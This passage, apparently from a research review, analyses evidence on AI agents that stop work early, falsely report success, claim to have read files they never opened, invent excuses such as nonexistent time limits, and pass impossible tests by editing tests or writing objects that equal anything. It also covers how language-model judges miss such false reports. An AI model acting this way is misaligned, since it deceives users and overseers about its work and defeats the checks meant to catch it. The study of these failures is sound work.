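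About a fifth of the steps ask the agent to make part of a software library faster without changing its output. The agent passes only if its speedup exceeds that of a reference solution, so correct work can still count as unfinished. The output was correct in 94.3% of attempts, and 88.2% of the failed attempts had correct output but were too slow. The required speedup is fixed in the hidden grader, so an agent can't check whether its code is fast enough unless the instruction also gives the number. It might make the code three times faster, see every available check pass, and stop in good faith while still short of the required speedup. This counts as a premature stop under the definition, but it is weak evidence of carelessness.

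### What agents check before they stop

Agents in Zeng and colleagues' runs typically stopped once they passed the public tests or tests they had written themselves. In one run, Fable 5.1 built a layout engine for web pages that passed every public test but got the size of floats (boxes that text flows around) wrong. Two public tests covered floats, compared with 22 hidden tests.

Tests that an agent writes for itself have a further weakness, because they encode the agent's own reading of the specification. Suppose there is a 0.30 chance that the agent has misread a requirement. If its tests share the misreading, they pass whether or not the code is right, and the chance of a misreading is still 0.30 afterwards. Now suppose that the agent runs an independent test suite that exposes 80% of such misreadings and passes all code without them. If the code passes, the chance of a misreading falls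 to

(0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70) ≈ 0.08.

An agent that treats both results as equally reassuring will become overconfident, as agent C was.

The passing runs of the same steps differed from the failing ones mainly in what they checked their work against. One step required an implementation of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. An Opus 5.5 run passed after finding and building BoGo, an existing conformance suite, and fixing the bugs it exposed. A Gemini 4 Argon run failed after testing only against one other implementation, OpenSSL. In another task, a GPT-6 Astra run upgraded a Java library without being asked, which changed how the program routed two web requests. A different run made the same upgrade but compared the program's behaviour with the original's, noticed the change and reverted the upgrade. Zeng and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, and some compare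 different models, so the cases don't establish how much an independent check raises the pass rate.

Some agents failed even though they had good evidence in front of them, so poor checks don't explain every failure. In one run, Qwen 3.8 Max reversed the arguments in an email command to match a test it had written, although the official specification in its workspace gave the correct order. In another task, Fable 5.1's own type checker, a tool that finds certain errors without running the code, flagged 11 methods, and the agent judged them acceptable. Zeng and colleagues describe such agents as explaining the evidence away. That description fits equally well whether an agent sincerely trusted the wrong source or cared more about a passing test than about the specification.

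An agent's choice of tests may reflect its objectives. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt describes Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 as very reluctant to test their work from end to end, preferring narrow tests they could be confident of passing. He guesses that training had associated visible test failures with low reward, but he is less confident of this than of his other views and thinks poor engineering taste is partly to blame.

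In one of Greenblatt's own tasks, the tests passed even though the agent had not finished the work. He asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other work while it waits, and to make the program interruptible. The agent added asynchronous versions of most functions, but it left the program using the old ones and did not make it interruptible. The existing tests passed because they ran the old code. The agent's report described the old functions as kept for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually done the conversion, it said it had not.

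### Early endings in research tasks

Research tasks don't usually come with tests, as coding tasks do. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 problems taken from published science and asked them to do everything from forming a hypothesis to writing the paper. Eight models attempted each problem once, with four hours per attempt. An AI judge then read the logs, code and reports and looked for 45 kinds of failure. It found "premature termination" in 129 of the 800 runs (16.1%) and flagged it with qualifications in another 108.

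The rate varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 5 had 6 such runs in 100 and Claude Opus 4.8 had 7, while Qwen 3.7 Max had 23 and GPT-5 mini had 44. The first three all ran in Claude Code, but GPT-5 mini was the only model in its harness, so its figure may partly reflect the harness.

Fei and colleagues define premature termination as giving up, or raising an error, at the first sign of friction. This definition is narrower than stopping early in general, and their own example does not fit it well. Qwen 3.7 Max ended a run after four turns and about 65 seconds without meeting any friction. It had written a hypothesis, then reported that the first stage was complete and that it was ready for its next instruction. The agent seems to have expected a person to reply, but its message ended the run.

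The same mistake appears under other labels. In one run, Qwen 3.7 Max started a forecasting job in the background, said it would check the results later and asked what to do next. The harness treated this as the end of the run and killed the job. Sonnet 5 did something similar while training a model to analyse heart scans. It measured the training speed three times, correcting its estimate as it went, then started the training and ended its turn, expecting a scheduled wake-up to resume it. The session closed first, and Sonnet 5 submitted no predictions.

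An agent trying to do as little as possible would be unlikely to measure this carefully. In these runs, the agent was wrong about what ending a message would do. Fei and colleagues classified the forecasting run as an "environment interaction failure" and the heart-scan run as an "engineering delivery failure", so the 16.1% figure leaves out some early endings and includes some that had nothing to do with giving up.

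There are other reasons to treat the figure as rough. Fei and colleagues did not break down failures by remaining budget, and they say they cannot rule out that pressure on resources caused some of the early endings. They compared the judge with human experts on 50 runs and found good agreement overall (a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), but published no separate figure for premature termination. They class premature termination with the patterns that require judging the agent's reasoning, and consider their rates for those patterns less reliable.

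Much more often, the agent identified a serious flaw while reviewing its own paper and then delivered the paper without fixing it. This happened in 82.5% of the research runs, and it resembles the 26% of failed coding steps in which the agent named a gap and stopped. One agent reported that a simple model for predicting the load on heating and cooling systems beat a neural network by 22.4%. The neural network barely did better than always guessing the average. In its review, the agent called the headline result "uninterpretable", and it still opened the abstract with that result. Retraining the network or adding a trivial baseline for comparison would have taken little work.

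Fei and colleagues take this as a sign that agents find flaws without acting on them. But their prompt may have encouraged this behaviour. They told agents to append a review in the voice of a sceptical outsider, naming the weakest point and the evidence that would change the verdict. The instructions for that stage did not include repairing the work. An agent could have regarded the criticism as another required part of the paper. The researchers did ask for an honestly hedged conclusion if the evidence was weak, so the unchanged abstract is harder to excuse than the failure to repair the work.

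### Stops as the context window fills

An agent can run out of room for text as well as time. A language model can take in only a certain amount of text at once, called its *context window*, and in a long run the instructions, messages and tool results gradually fill it. The harness must then end the run or *compact* the record by replacing older parts with a summary, which can lose details the agent needs. Zeng and colleagues measured how much time agents had left but not how much of the context window, so some of their early stops may have come from agents whose context windows were nearly full.

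Greenblatt describes early stops that seem to be related to the context limit. He had been running Opus 4.5 and 4.6 unsupervised for long periods, mostly on difficult work that is hard to check. According to Redwood Research, Opus 4.5 fairly consistently left parts of large, loosely specified tasks undone and then claimed to have finished. This tended to happen near the end of its 200,000-token context window, and it often finished just before it ran out. Opus 4.6, which has a million-token window, also stopped early, but typically after some 500,000 to 700,000 tokens, and the problem was less severe.

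A general aversion to long contexts, which grows as the window fills, fits these figures better than two simpler explanations. If both models stopped only because the window was about to run out, Opus 4.6 would have continued for another 300,000 to 500,000 tokens. If both stopped after the same amount of text, Opus 4.6 would have stopped much sooner than it did. Greenblatt suggests that training might have penalized length, or that the training harnesses might have cut off runs that reached the limit, causing them to fail. An agent trained in either way could expect a penalty or a failed run if it continued, even in a harness that compacts the record without trouble.

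By the time its window is full, an agent has usually also done a lot of work, and what remains may be the part it found hardest. Greenblatt noticed that the models tended to skip the trickier parts, where they were more likely to fail and where a program couldn't easily check the result. A full window alone would not explain why they skipped those parts in particular. An experimenter could separate the effects of a full window and hard remaining work by giving the same model the same half-finished code twice, once with the full record of the work and once with a short summary. In Greenblatt's eventual setup, which loosely resembled this test, a second AI reviewed what was missing and a new agent with an empty window continued the work. This often helped, but the new agent also received a smaller and more explicit task, so it is unclear how much the empty window contributed.

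Redwood Research recounts his attempts to keep Opus 4.5 working. He first told it to be thorough and to overcome its bias towards stopping early, but it often ignored these instructions. A checklist to complete before exiting helped somewhat, as did a separate reviewer. When the reviewer found something missing, the agent would say it was a matter for future work or cite time constraints that did not exist. He then set the harness to end the run only after the agent wrote a sentence declaring that it had completed the task and the checklist. The agent sometimes wrote this sentence when it was untrue.

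If the agent had merely forgotten part of the task, the checklist and the reviewer should have fixed the problem. The invented time constraints suggest that something else pushed it to stop and that it came up with the reasons afterwards. When questioned, the agent agreed that it had been looking for an excuse to stop. Greenblatt puts little weight on this confession, since Opus 4.5 probably can't observe its own motives much better than another AI reading the transcript could. He also found that stating a budget gave the agent another excuse to stop, and he recommends setting budgets very high. In Multi-step SWE, by contrast, agents had a real budget and a visible timer but seldom cited time as their reason for stopping. The models and tasks differ too much to tell why.

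Greenblatt's observations are one user's impressions, without counts or a control group. He used the models in unusual ways that he thinks make such problems more common. His work also changed at about the time Opus 4.6 came out, which makes the two models hard to compare. A remedy for one model could harm another. He found that a very thorough checklist made Opus 4.6 worse overall, because it wasted too much time going through the items.

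There is less evidence on whether later models stop because their context window is filling. Greenblatt had only public documents on Claude Mythos Preview, and guessed that it was somewhat better but not hugely so. In Redwood Research's post, he also expected large improvements within a year on the problem of models stopping for no good reason, and he was more confident about this than about improvements on overselling. The results for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 show that newer Claude models still stop with required work undone and time left, but they don't show whether a filling context window contributes.

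### Which explanations these stops weaken

Lack of time is the easiest explanation to set aside, at least for the six models in Multi-step SWE that usually left more than an hour unused. It remains plausible for many failures of Qwen 3.8 Max and MiMo 2.6 Pro, and the AutoResearch figures don't rule it out. Lack of skill is a weaker explanation for steps that a model passed in some runs and failed in others, but it is still a good one for steps that a model never passed. An agent that correctly expects to fail those steps may be right to stop.

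The agent may have believed the work was complete in many of the stops where it reported no shortcoming, particularly where its own tests repeated its misreading. That belief can't explain the 26% of failed steps in which the agent named a problem, unless it thought the problem didn't matter. Greenblatt's exchanges with Opus 4.5 also weaken this explanation, because the model admitted that it had not finished as soon as he asked. But his question may have prompted a check it had not made before, so the admission doesn't prove that it knew all along.

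An objective of looking successful to the reader doesn't explain those 26% well, because an agent with that objective has a reason to leave the failing check out of its report. An agent whose only objective is to pass the hidden tests loses nothing by mentioning the failure. But it should use the spare hour to fix the problem, unless it expects to fail or judges that the fix is not worth the extra work.

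None of the findings is strong evidence against a penalty for further work, a trained habit or a low bar as the explanation for stopping. Under all three, an agent can know of a fault and stop anyway. The similar length of passing and failing sessions fits a habit well, while the invented excuses and the early exits as the context window fills fit a penalty. An agent with a low bar might stop in either situation. Telling the three apart would require changes that these benchmarks did not make, such as giving the agent visibly worse code at the same point in its run, or removing the disadvantage of a longer record while keeping the task the same.

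## Reporting success that the evidence contradicts

Many agents that stop early also report that they have finished. Such a report is a false success if the environment contradicts it, and an overclaim if the agent's own record contradicts it. A report can be both.

The difference matters for inferring objectives. Suppose that an agent puts the chance that a claim is true at *p*. As before, let *f* be its loss from a false claim of completion and *u* its loss from withholding a true one. Making the claim has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*f* and withholding it has an expected loss of *pu*, so the agent makes the claim when

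*p* ≥ *f* / (*f* + *u*).

An agent that minds a false claim (*f*) four times as much as a missed one (*u*) needs a *p* of at least 0.80 to report success. Passing tests can easily raise *p* that high, and if the tests share the agent's misreading, it will report a false success even though it cares a good deal about the truth. Suppose instead that an agent has opened one of 240 files and claims to have read them all. A mistaken belief about the environment can't explain this claim. If the agent consults its record, it puts *p* close to zero, so it would make the claim only if *f* were tiny compared with *u*.

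A model may also report success that the evidence contradicts because it is mistaken about the record, even though the record is part of its input. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave a model a mathematical proof with one faulty step and asked it to sign the proof off. In the runs that approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form and said that it had checked the argument line by line and found every step justified. The faulty step was the only one in the file with no justification. This looks more like the model reading what it expected to see than hiding a fault, although the researchers offer that only as an interpretation. Showing intent would require evidence that the model took its claim to be false when it made it, which neither a false success nor an overclaim provides.

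### False success in customer-service and app tasks

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) counted false successes in recorded runs of two benchmarks. In tau2-bench, an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telecom company, and a program compares the final state of the environment with the state the task required. Eight models produced the 9,876 runs, 1,730 of which failed.

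Advani sorted the failures by searching each closing message for set phrases. Wording such as "successfully" marked a claim of success, while "unable to process" or a transfer to a human marked an honest failure. Messages that matched both lists or neither counted as ambiguous. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases. A human reader agreed with 91.5% of the labels in a sample of 200 failures.

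These labels depend only on the wording and the overall result. An agent that issued the wrong refund and truthfully called it "processed" counts the same as one that issued no refund but said it had. So the 616 cases mix honest mistakes about what the task required with reports of actions that never happened. The other category is also broad, because it includes messages ending in "shall I proceed?", which may come from an agent that was waiting for an answer.

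False successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2, 30% to 35% for the two Claude models and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Advani read the reasoning that the Qwen model writes before it answers and found that, in the false successes, the model argued that the requested action should have worked but did not check whether it had. This reasoning could come from overconfidence or from a desire to look successful.

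The other benchmark, AppWorld, covers tasks in apps for email, payments, music and shopping. Agents end a run by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so nobody has to interpret their wording. In 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, the agent had written "success". The models were GPT-4o and others of its generation, so the figure is weak evidence about current agents.

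Advani excluded two of the four AppWorld agent designs because they wrote "success" 2,602 times and never wrote "fail". With those designs, the status shows only that the agent reached the end of its procedure, not what the model believed or was trying to achieve.

In the two remaining designs, false claims were more common among failures on the easiest tasks (88.2%) than on the hardest (70.1%). On easy tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had made 23 calls on average, compared with 37 for those that admitted failure. The agents that made false claims had often looked up data and changed nothing before declaring the task done. If agents made false claims mainly to escape hard work, we would expect more of them among failures on the hardest tasks. But the comparison includes only failures, and runs that fail an easy task may be unusual in other ways.

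### Whether a user who can check makes a difference

In tau2-bench's telecom domain, only 15 of 442 failures (3%) were false successes. The simulated customer in telecom can independently check whether the problem is fixed, while in the airline and retail domains only the agent can change the records. Advani notes that a single domain with 15 cases can't separate the effect of checking from other differences, and doesn't claim that agents report honestly when they expect someone to check.

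The published counts allow a further test. The last two columns below divide by all runs instead of only the failed ones.

| Domain | Runs | Runs that failed | False success, share of failures | Honest failure, share of failures | False success, share of all runs | Honest failure, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 22% | 45% | 38% | 9.8% | 8.3% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 22% | 47% | 28% | 10.4% | 6.2% |
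| Telecom | 4,050 | 11% | 3% | 79% | 0.4% | 8.6% |

Real successes, rather than admissions of failure, seem to have replaced the false successes in telecom. Honest failures stayed at about the same level as in the airline domain, and the overall failure rate halved. If checking had only made agents admit failures they would otherwise have hidden, honest failures in telecom should have risen to about 17% of all runs.

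One plausible reason is that the customer's checks expose the agent's mistakes. When a customer replies that the phone still has no signal, an overconfident agent learns that it was wrong and can fix the problem before the conversation ends. This would happen whatever the agent's objective was. But an agent that seeks acceptance, like agent B earlier, might also work harder when it knows that the customer can see the result. The telecom tasks may also be easier, or their failures may be harder to mistake for success.

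The choice of phrases probably isn't the main explanation. Several mention refunds, reservations and orders, which suit an airline or a shop better than a telecom company. But a telecom claim that matched no phrase would have counted as ambiguous, and even if all the ambiguous telecom failures were false successes, the share would reach only 21%.

An experimenter could test whether agents respond to being checked by keeping the domain the same and telling only some agents in advance that the customer will check their work. The customer would check every agent's work but say nothing until the agent had sent its final report. Because the check could not correct any agent's mistakes before the report, a difference between the two groups would have to come from what the agents expected.

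### Why language-model judges missed false successes

Developers often have another language model read the record of a run and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges on 295 of the tau2-bench runs and scored them by AUROC, here the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives 0.5. The highest score was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 judging without the agent's closing message. Giving Sonnet the full run and the task's official specification did not improve on that score.

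Advani's explanation is that confident wording misleads the judges. Three judges gave much lower failure scores to runs with a confident closing message than to runs whose closing message admitted failure. Part of that gap is reasonable, since an admission of failure is good evidence of failure. In a more direct test, GPT-4o rewrote honest admissions as confident claims and left the tool calls unchanged. Each of two judges changed its verdict in 11 of 45 cases, so wording does sway these judges, but usually not enough to change the verdict. Removing the closing message also raised Sonnet's score only from 0.58 to 0.64, so something else was making the task hard.

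The records did contain usable signs of false success. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies scored about 0.83 on tasks it was not trained on. When it flagged the 10% of runs it rated most suspicious, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, although half of its flags were false alarms. All five judges are older than the strongest models of 2026, which may do better.

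### Repeated wrong answers and one-sided mistakes

Some false successes come from a misreading that the model repeats every time. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times each on 50 repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a vetted subset of SWE-bench. Mehta compared how often the models submitted a patch with how often the patch passed the project's tests. Submitting a patch signals that the agent has finished, though it doesn't state that the patch works.

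| Model | Runs with a submission | Runs that passed | Tasks submitted five times and never passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 65% | 7 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 of 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 of 50 |

In one task, Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, silently converted a certain kind of array when a user added it to a table. The fix was to remove the conversion, but Claude misread the task as keeping the conversion and adding a warning. It spent 30 to 50 steps on this in each of its five runs. GPT-5 made the same mistake and finished in seven steps. An agent indifferent to correctness would have little reason to spend 50 steps on a warning, so Claude's runs look like honest attempts at the wrong task.

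Mehta argues that such misreadings are typical, because the five failed patches for a task resembled each other far more than they resembled patches for other tasks. This is weak evidence, since any two patches for the same task are likely to change the same code. GPT-5's patches for the same task had an average similarity of 0.29 across all tasks and 0.27 on the tasks it always failed, apparently on the same measure. Faulty tests could also explain some of the repeated failures, especially on the eight tasks that no model solved.

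Requiring agents to state their understanding of the bug before editing barely changed their pass rates. GPT-5's rose from 44.4% to 46.0%, and Claude's fell from 65.2% to 64.8%. This is what one would expect if the agents had sincerely misread the bug, because writing down a wrong interpretation doesn't correct it.

Mehta treats Gemini's missing submissions as a more honest way to fail. But in at least one task, all five Gemini runs hit the 250-step limit while repeating the same search commands. The limit ended those runs, so they don't show that Gemini judged its work inadequate and declined to submit it.

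In the robot tasks of Lyu and colleagues, agents gave an explicit verdict, so mistakes in both directions can be compared. Across all nine systems, agents gave a verdict on 146 failed attempts and wrongly claimed success on 74 of them. They gave a verdict on 175 successful attempts and wrongly reported failure on only 2. An agent that wrongly judges that it has failed can keep working, whereas one that wrongly judges that it has succeeded stops and reports success. The decision to stop therefore filters out most false reports of failure, even for an agent that weighs both mistakes equally, so the gap doesn't have to mean that agents care more about appearing to succeed than about being right.

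The agents also had good reason to be unsure. They judged the result from camera images and feedback from the robot, and their instructions did not give the exact thresholds that the hidden program used. An agent might report success after seeing two cans that appear to be in a box, even though one is slightly too far from its target to pass the hidden program's check.

Claude Opus 5 attempted these tasks in two harnesses. Among the failed attempts on which it gave a verdict, it wrongly claimed success on 13 of 27 in the first harness and 11 of 23 in the second, about 48% in both. It got as far as giving a verdict less often in the second. The counts are small, but they suggest that the tendency comes more from the model than from the software around it.

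### Reports of reading files that the agent never opened

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench to compare an agent's report with the record of what it did. In each of five scenarios, an agent reviews a collection of files and writes a short brief. In one it plans a software team's work from 519 documents, in another it vets 240 mathematical proofs, and in the other three it reviews code repositories of 100 to 221 files. The prompt asks the agent to say how it scoped its review, so keeping the brief short is a poor excuse for not mentioning a gap. Twelve models attempted each scenario 20 times, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code reviews. That left 1,140 runs.

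A program counted a file as "touched" by the agent if at least one line unique to that file appeared in the result of a tool call. Lines read by subagents, which are other model instances that do part of the work and report back, also counted. This measure is lenient, since agents had read less than half of the lines in 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, and claiming a thorough review in those runs did not count as an overclaim. Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%).

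Claude Opus 4.8 judged the final reports from these incomplete runs. Using lists of the files the agent had and hadn't touched, it decided whether each report admitted the gap, left it unmentioned or explicitly claimed a complete review. This was a much easier task than the one Advani's judges had, because the judge didn't have to work out what the agent had done. When Smyth and colleagues repeated each judgment eight times, all eight agreed in 91.1% of cases. This shows that the judge was consistent, but not that it was right. Most of the disagreement was over whether a report had made an explicit claim or just left the gap unmentioned.

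The table gives the results for six of the models and for all twelve together.

| Model | Touched every file | Admitted the gap | Left the gap unmentioned | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 13% | 14% | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 3% | 31% | 44% |
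| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| All twelve models | 32.1% | 13.3% | 18.7% | 35.9% |

Smyth and colleagues call the last two columns "misleading". Together, these columns make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs. Only the final column, with 52.8% of incomplete runs, contains overclaims in the narrow sense. The distinction affects how the models compare. Opus 5 always mentioned coverage, truthfully or falsely. Grok 4.6 seldom made a false claim, but it usually let the reader assume that the review was complete. In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra truthfully reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had never opened 85 of them.

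Some of the explicit claims were far from the truth. Sonnet 5 touched one of the 240 proofs but reported reading all 240 in full. Opus 5 touched 175 of 221 code files but wrote that it had read every one, "not a sample". In another run, however, Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and warned that the unread ones were the main gap in its review. So Opus 5 can keep track of what it has read and report it accurately, at least some of the time.

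Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. An agent that has read 238 files out of 240 may have lost count, but if that were the main cause, false claims would be concentrated among nearly complete reviews.

An agent may also be honestly mistaken if it runs one command to print hundreds of files, receives a shortened result and takes the command as proof that it has read them all. Smyth and colleagues count only text that reached a model, so they would correctly mark the review as incomplete, even though the agent's claim was sincere. Anyone with the records could test this explanation by checking how often agents claimed to have read files that none of their commands tried to print.

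Each scenario also contained between one and four planted defects. Agents that overclaimed missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. The false claim itself didn't cause the misses, since agents that admitted a gap missed even more (76.8%). Across all runs, agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the evidence for them and 1.8% when they had not. Admitting a gap does, however, warn the user to look further.

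These rates don't show how often agents overclaim in everyday work. The researchers designed the scenarios mainly by testing Claude Opus models and chose large collections because smaller ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. The repeated runs also cover only five scenarios, and results varied a good deal between them.

*AgentSWE* (2026) provides a smaller comparison, using coding agents that build or improve other agents. Its evaluators checked each builder's final report against the record and found nine that the record contradicted, all of which claimed completion. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports of partial work or failure. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol said that its final program produced the required output on two development cases, but the program differed from every version it had run. It had probably tested an earlier version and then made one more edit. Such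 a slip can be innocent, but all nine errors made the work look better. The filtering that may explain the robot results explains less here, because an agent can overstate or understate what it has tested whenever it stops.

### When subagents do part of the reading

Smyth and colleagues also tested whether splitting the reading among subagents would help. They ran six Claude and GPT-5.6 models another 1,200 times, requiring subagents in half of the runs and forbidding them in the other half. With subagents, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

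The total number of misleading reviews fell from 276 to 183 with delegation, so these results don't show that delegation made the agents less honest. Delegation also raised the average share of files touched from 86.9% to 97.3%, which probably made the remaining gaps smaller and easier to overlook. For Opus 5, only six reviews with subagents were incomplete.

When an agent uses subagents, the one that writes the final report may not see what the others read. If a subagent claims to have read all of its files, the main agent can repeat the claim in good faith, even if it is false. Anthropic acknowledges this problem in its system card for Opus 5, which describes its testing of the model. Smyth and colleagues quote the card as saying that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

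The runs without subagents are therefore better evidence about objectives, because no other agent could have misinformed the one writing the report. That agent still claimed a complete review in 207 of the 342 incomplete runs (60.5%). The main remaining explanations are that it failed to consult its own record, wrote a customary closing statement without checking it, or gave little weight to avoiding a false claim.

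### Reports in real coding sessions

In real sessions, nobody plants defects or hides tests, so researchers have to rely on the conversation and the agent's record. The share of misreports that Tang and colleagues found among developers' objections corresponds to about 3,600 episodes. Because a session can contain more than one episode, at most 18% of their 20,574 sessions included a misreport that a developer noticed and objected to. Misreports made up a larger share of objections for agents that developers ran from a command line (26.66%) than for agents built into a code editor (20.36%).

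Tang and colleagues also found that misreporting made up a growing share of these episodes over time. But the overall rate of episodes was falling, so false reports may not have become more common and may only have declined more slowly than other problems.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, estimated how common the problem is without relying on complaints. They sampled 435 work reports from SWE-chat, one of the two collections that Tang and colleagues used, and compared each report with the agent's record up to that point. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%). This is well above 18%, which fits the idea that developers miss many false reports. But the two figures measure different things, because Yang and colleagues count a report as unfaithful, however long it is, if even one claim contradicts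 the record or goes further than the record supports.

They also studied 339 claims that an agent had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged it. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated its success. In one session, the agent added code to create missing database tables and said that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When challenged, the agent found that its code discarded every database instruction because each one began with a comment. The agent had made the change it described but was wrong about its effect, which could easily have been a sincere mistake. Users sent an average of 4.3 further messages to deal with a disputed report.

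Developers also look for such reports in their own testing. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models score "false completion claims" and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic. They quote no rates from either company, so this shows that the developers recognise the problem, but not how common it is.

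Language models can be better at finding unfaithful claims than Advani's results might suggest. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra both the report and the record and asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It scored about 80% on macro-F1, which averages performance on faithful and unfaithful reports, and 93% when given detailed instructions on what to compare. These scores aren't directly comparable with Advani's, Astra is much newer than Advani's judges, and the tasks differ. A reader can check the record to see whether an agent ran a test it claims to have run, but the record of a false success may not show what state the environment ended in.

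## Giving up and declaring a task impossible

An agent gives up when it stops and reports that it can't do the task or won't pursue it further. This tells the user that the work is unfinished, but giving up can be a mistake. The agent may correctly report that a task is impossible, for instance because the file it was asked to summarize doesn't exist. It may also call a feasible task impossible, or abandon the work without giving a reason. An honest report of partial work is a separate case. The Opus 5 agent that reported reading 74 of 240 proofs didn't claim that the others were unreadable. Advani's count of honest failures includes every transfer to a human, so it mixes several of these cases.

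An agent that correctly reports failure may also have given up too soon. In the robot tasks of Lyu and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra failed all three attempts at only three of the 25 tasks. Those tasks account for at most nine of its 14 correct reports of failure, so at least five concern tasks that it completed in another attempt. It may still have been right to stop in those cases if, for example, it had knocked an object out of reach.

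*Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) distinguishes whether a task is feasible, whether the agent believes it is feasible, and whether the agent commits to it or declines it. An agent can therefore go wrong by misjudging the task or by acting against its own judgment.

### Why a low rate of giving up is no virtue

Suppose three agents each receive 80 feasible tasks and 20 impossible ones. When an agent doesn't give up on a task, it completes the task if it is feasible and falsely reports success if it is impossible.

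| Agent | Gives up on feasible tasks | Gives up on impossible tasks | Overall rate of giving up | Tasks completed | False successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never gives up | 0 | 0 | 0% | 80 | 20 |
| Usually recognizes impossible tasks | 4 | 16 | 20% | 76 | 4 |
| Gives up at random | 16 | 4 | 20% | 64 | 16 |

The agent that never gives up completes the most tasks, but a fifth of its reports are false. The other two agents give up equally often, but one is far more useful than the other. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs to know how often each agent gives up on feasible tasks and how often it fails to give up on impossible ones. A benchmark that contains only feasible tasks measures only the first rate.

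### Why tasks with no solution are informative

On an ordinary task, an agent may falsely report success because its objective penalizes further work. But if an agent recognizes that a task is impossible, reporting "done" and reporting "cannot be done" both end the run, so they save the same work. A penalty for further work therefore can't explain why it would report "done". As when an agent claims to have read files it never opened, the likelier explanation is that its objective gives very little weight to avoiding false claims.

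*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) goes further and argues that any reported success on an impossible task must indicate an unintended shortcut. That claim is too strong, because the agent may not have noticed that the task can't be done.

Agents often fail to notice that a task is impossible, even when asked to check. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, ran three strong models on tasks from four existing collections, identified the tools that all the successful runs had used, and removed them. This produced 1,036 tasks. Human reviewers checked 283 of them and confirmed that over 94% were infeasible. Nine models then had to judge whether each task was feasible before starting it, and answer STOP if a necessary tool was missing. On average across the collections, GPT-5.5 wrongly continued on 23.5% of the infeasible tasks and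 Qwen3.5-9B on 73.9%.

How often a model continued on an infeasible task depended heavily on the setting. DeepSeek-V4-Flash continued on 29.4% of such tasks in a collection of function calls, but on 99.1% in simulated customer service, where tasks take longer and involve a conversation. These figures don't cover the opposite error, stopping on a feasible task. Cheng and colleagues measured success on the original tasks separately from the feasibility judgments, so the success rates don't show how often a model would have made that error.

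*MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) describes agents that operate a computer through its screen. When the task didn't match what was on the screen, some invented buttons, filled in the wrong fields or reported success early. They could have reported that the task was infeasible or messaged the user instead.

### Passing tests that correct code cannot pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made coding tasks impossible by altering their tests. In the "one-off" version, one test requires a wrong value, so correct code fails. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require two different results from the same input. They altered 103 short programming problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified in both ways. They told agents not to modify the tests and to stop if a test contradicted the specification. They counted every pass as cheating. GPT-5 passed 76%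 of the one-off repair tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off short problems.

An agent that passes a one-off task may have made an honest mistake. In one repair task, the agent had to make Django, a web framework, use a new option name instead of an outdated one, but the altered test expected the value of the outdated option. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that satisfied the test and described this as keeping backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues say it is unclear whether Opus 4.1 had misunderstood the task or was making an excuse.

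Passing conflicting tests is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. GPT-5 wrote a class whose objects counted as equal to any string, so that contradictory tests would both pass. In another run, o3 made two objects compare as unequal at first and equal later. Both solutions took more work than stopping would have, so an aversion to work doesn't explain them either.

Claude models mostly edited the tests instead. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed a faulty test and left a comment that correctly explained why the original could not pass. This broke a clear instruction, but anyone reading the file could see what the model had done and why. The edit and GPT-5's class count equally toward the cheating rate.

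A low cheating rate can also reflect a lack of skill, because failed attempts to cheat don't count. More capable models generally had higher rates, and agents cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks.

### Answering from files the agent could not read

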